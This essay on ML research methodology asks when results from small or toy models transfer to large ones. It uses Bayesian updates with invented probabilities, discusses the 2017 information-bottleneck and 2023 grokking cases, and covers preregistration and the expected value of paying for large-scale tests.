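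Suppose a method improves some score by 8% at 4 million parameters and 4% at 34 million. If the gain keeps halving with every eightfold increase in size, it will be 2% at 270 million and about 0.3% at 70 billion. A researcher who measures a 2% gain at 270 million should therefore be less confident that the method is worth using at scale, while 4% would suggest that the gain has levelled off.

Even a steady trend is limited evidence. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone can't establish that a result extends to larger models or other training recipes, and that calling a trend a scaling law usually assumes it extends that far.

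A trend can also fail because the experiment was flawed. Lourie and colleagues check whether the best losses from a random search follow the distribution expected near an optimum, and whether a scaling law appears. If either check fails, they suspect the tuning, the model or the code. A researcher should rule out bad tuning and bugs before giving up on the finding.

The last check before training a large model is to look for the predicted signature in public checkpoints. The researcher should first write down the signature, a threshold, and a control, such as the same measurement on random weights. A clear match should raise confidence more than any result from the toy model, because developers trained the public models in the usual way. Finding no match counts for less if the checkpoints are too far apart to catch a brief transition. When suitable checkpoints already exist, this check can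 take fewer resources than training models of several sizes, so it makes sense to do it sooner.

### How far one result should move confidence

Bayes' rule turns these judgements into numbers. If p is the probability that a finding transfers, its odds are p/(1 − p), and a passed test changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if it transfers) / P(pass if it does not)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a finding has a 0.2 probability of transferring, as in the phenomenon-and-mechanism example, and passes a test with probability 0.8 if it transfers and 0.3 if it doesn't. The starting odds are 0.25. One pass multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, which raises the odds to 0.67 and the probability to 0.40. A second, independent pass raises the odds to 1.78 and the probability to 0.64.

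| Result | Probability that the finding transfers |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.20 |
| One pass | 0.40 |
| Two independent passes | 0.64 |
| Two strongly correlated passes | 0.41 |
| One pass, reported as the best of five attempts | 0.23 |
| One failure | 0.07 |
| One pass and one independent failure | 0.16 |

Two passed tests count for less when they are correlated, because one flaw can produce both passes. For example, two experiments that use the same badly shuffled training text may both favour the same optimizer. Suppose a finding that has passed the first test will pass the second with probability 0.95 if it transfers and 0.9 if it does not. Passing the second test then multiplies the odds of transfer by only 1.06, which raises confidence that the finding transfers from 0.40 to 0.41. A researcher with money for two tests should choose two that are unlikely to fail for the same reason,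 such as one with a new estimator and one with a larger model.

Selective reporting similarly makes a pass weaker evidence. If a researcher runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, a finding that doesn't transfer still has an 83% chance of passing at least once. A pass then raises confidence from 0.20 to only 0.23.

The result also depends on the researcher's starting probability. Two independent passes raise a probability of 0.05 to 0.27, and a probability of 0.5 to 0.88. With so little data on how often mechanisms and methods transfer, two careful people can reasonably disagree this much.

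### Applying the checks to two past findings

"Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" (2017) based its claim that networks compress information about their inputs during training on very small tanh networks. Most large image networks already used ReLU, so the activation function was an obvious difference. The measurement was also weak, because the reported loss of information depended on the bins used to estimate it.

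Both problems were easy to test, because networks that small train quickly. A researcher could have replaced tanh with ReLU and moved the bins. When critics did so in 2018, the effect mostly disappeared. With the invented numbers above, the first failure alone would have cut confidence from 0.20 to 0.07.

The January 2023 paper on modular addition made one claim about late generalization, or grokking, and another about the circuit that does the adding. Comparing the toy model's training conditions with those of frontier models separates the two claims, because the late generalization came from thousands of passes over a tiny dataset. Power and colleagues had already shown that more data shortens the delay, so a researcher in 2023 had good reason to expect no grokking in single-pass pretraining.

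The circuit needed only a task with a repeating pattern, and the last digits of decimal numbers also repeat. The evidence for it was also stronger, because Nanda and colleagues removed the proposed mechanism and saw the network fail. GPT-2 and GPT-J were already public, so researchers could have looked for regular waves in how those models represent numbers. Other researchers found such waves in 2024 and 2025.

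The same checks could have led a researcher to drop the circuit by mistake. Someone who first trained a language model on addition from random weights, as Zhou and colleagues later did, would have found no short waves and might have stopped. A search for the toy network's exact frequencies would also have failed, because they were arbitrary. The predicted signature should include only what follows from the task, which here was a few regular waves of unspecified period.

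Hindsight makes both cases look easier to judge than they were. A reader who knows that ReLU networks mostly did not compress will notice tanh among the many unusual features of the 2017 experiment, but a researcher at the time might have worried more about the tiny set of inputs. Two cases with known outcomes are enough to illustrate the checks but not to validate them. To test the checks, researchers would use them to assign probabilities to new findings now, then score those probabilities later. If they gave 0.64 to each of 50 findings, about 32 should transfer if the probabilities are well calibrated.

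### Is it worth explaining a toy phenomenon?

Checking whether a finding transfers takes time even when the checks need little compute, and researchers disagree about how much of that effort is worthwhile. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that several famous phenomena rarely occur in practice and are useful mainly for refining broad theories. The original papers on grokking, lottery tickets and double descent together had 7,272 citations by June 2025. In double descent, test error falls, rises, then falls again as a network gains parameters. Suitable regularization can remove the rise, which may explain why scaling studies of language models generally don't show it.

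An explanation can easily fit a phenomenon and still be worthless. Researchers rounded the weights of trained networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking. The match is trivial because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so networks with small weights contain few primes, and the count rises as the weights grow. A method that encouraged prime weights would be useless. An explanation developed to fit one phenomenon should therefore get little credit for fitting it.

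Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want researchers to stop studying these phenomena. They credit grokking with prompting work on numerical errors in the softmax, and lottery tickets with influencing methods that fine-tune only a few of a model's weights. They argue that predictions of which explanations will be useful are noisy but better than chance, and that funding agencies already rely on such predictions.

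Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that solvable models are helping to build a predictive science, and one of their examples began as a curiosity of deep linear networks. Under gradient flow, the quantity

W_ℓ W_ℓᵀ − W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ W_{ℓ+1}

stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers, where W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ. In the one-neuron network used earlier, this is the constant u² − v². Researchers later traced the constant to a symmetry: multiplying one layer by a factor and dividing the next by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Other symmetries led them to conserved quantities in ReLU networks, normalization layers and attention. Minibatch training breaks these laws slightly and predictably.

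Their practical evidence includes learning rates that transfer across widths and a rule for changing the batch size. In plain SGD, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate keeps training on nearly the same path if the number of examples stays the same. For Adam and similar optimizers, the learning rate should in theory rise with the square root of the batch size instead, or by about 41% when the batch size doubles. A 2025 theory also reproduces the whole path of full-batch training in realistic networks by modeling it as gradient flow with a penalty on curvature.

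Simon and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents from the data and architecture, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They also expect a mature theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. They describe a belief shared by many theorists, which they call the discretization hypothesis, that a finite network approximates an infinitely large one. If it is true, a properly scaled small model is a coarser version of a large one, and its errors should shrink as it grows. A benefit that only finite size can provide would refute the hypothesis, but nobody has yet stated it precisely.

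Both papers value explanations that make predictions outside the setting where researchers found them, as the conservation laws did and the prime numbers did not. They disagree about how much current research resembles each example. Neither paper settles this, because both rely on chosen examples instead of counting how many toy explanations later made successful predictions. A researcher can weigh a particular finding without resolving the general dispute by asking whether its explanation has already predicted something new. If it has, the researcher should start with a higher probability that the finding will transfer.

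### Writing the prediction down first

Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which makes it harder to present an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes how a researcher posts the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that time-stamps them, then follows the plan as closely as possible. Readers can then tell whether a result came from a single planned test or was the best of five attempts. In the invented example, confidence is 0.40 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

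Pre-registration needs some changes for machine learning. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose doing it in two stages. Researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines before training, then register again before using the final test data. They should choose the measure first because it can change how well a model appears to perform. In an earlier study of social media, the same data and model predicted whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts with close to 100% accuracy, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Several machine learning researchers who tried the two-stage form might have reported biased results without it.

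When a study compares methods, the plan should also cover tuning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating the range of hyperparameters in advance, or at least the procedure for choosing them. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people disagree about whether reviewers should assess the plan. Review has an advantage for questions of transfer because a journal that accepts a study before the results exist can publish a failed search for a toy circuit as readily as a successful one.

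Researchers can also preregister predictions for large training runs. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower, which is good for the model but still counts as forecast error, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the size of that error. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also link experiments to public discussion threads and training logs, where outsiders can see what the team tried.

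### When to pay for a large test

A large test is worth paying for when it could change a decision and costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Let F be the cost of acting on a finding that does not transfer, V the cost of dropping one that does, and p the probability that it transfers. Without a test,

expected cost of acting = (1 − p)F

expected cost of dropping = pV

Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting on a false finding would waste $2 million of training and that dropping a true one would forgo $3 million in savings. Without further testing, the researcher would choose the option with the lower expected loss, so even a perfect test is worth no more than that loss.

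| Probability that it transfers | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of dropping | Most a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | $1.86 million | $0.21 million | $0.21 million |
| 0.20 | $1.60 million | $0.60 million | $0.60 million |
| 0.40 | $1.20 million | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |
| 0.64 | $0.72 million | $1.92 million | $0.72 million |

The test is most useful at 0.40, where acting on the finding and dropping it have the same expected loss. It is much less useful for a finding that has already failed a quick check.

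The compute needed to test a finding depends on the kind of claim. To find out whether a phenomenon occurs, a developer can add a measurement to a run that is already planned, but testing a new optimizer properly takes a second large run with a tuned baseline. A mistake can also waste less compute than it seems. If a developer can notice a bad learning-rate schedule early and switch back, F is only the compute used up to that point.

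Real tests also sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a large test costs $500,000, and a finding passes it with probability 0.9 if it transfers and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the probability of transfer is 0.40 before the test, wrong decisions would cost $240,000 on average with the test and $1.2 million without it. The test is therefore worth $960,000, well above its price.

A cheaper test may still be the better purchase. When data grows in proportion to model size, a run at a tenth of the size costs about a hundredth as much, or $5,000 here. If a finding passes that run with probability 0.8 when it transfers and 0.3 when it doesn't, the smaller test is worth $600,000. A pass would put confidence that the finding transfers at 0.64 and the value of the large test at about $460,000. A failure would put them at 0.16 and about $260,000. Either way, the large test would then be worth less than its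 $500,000 cost.
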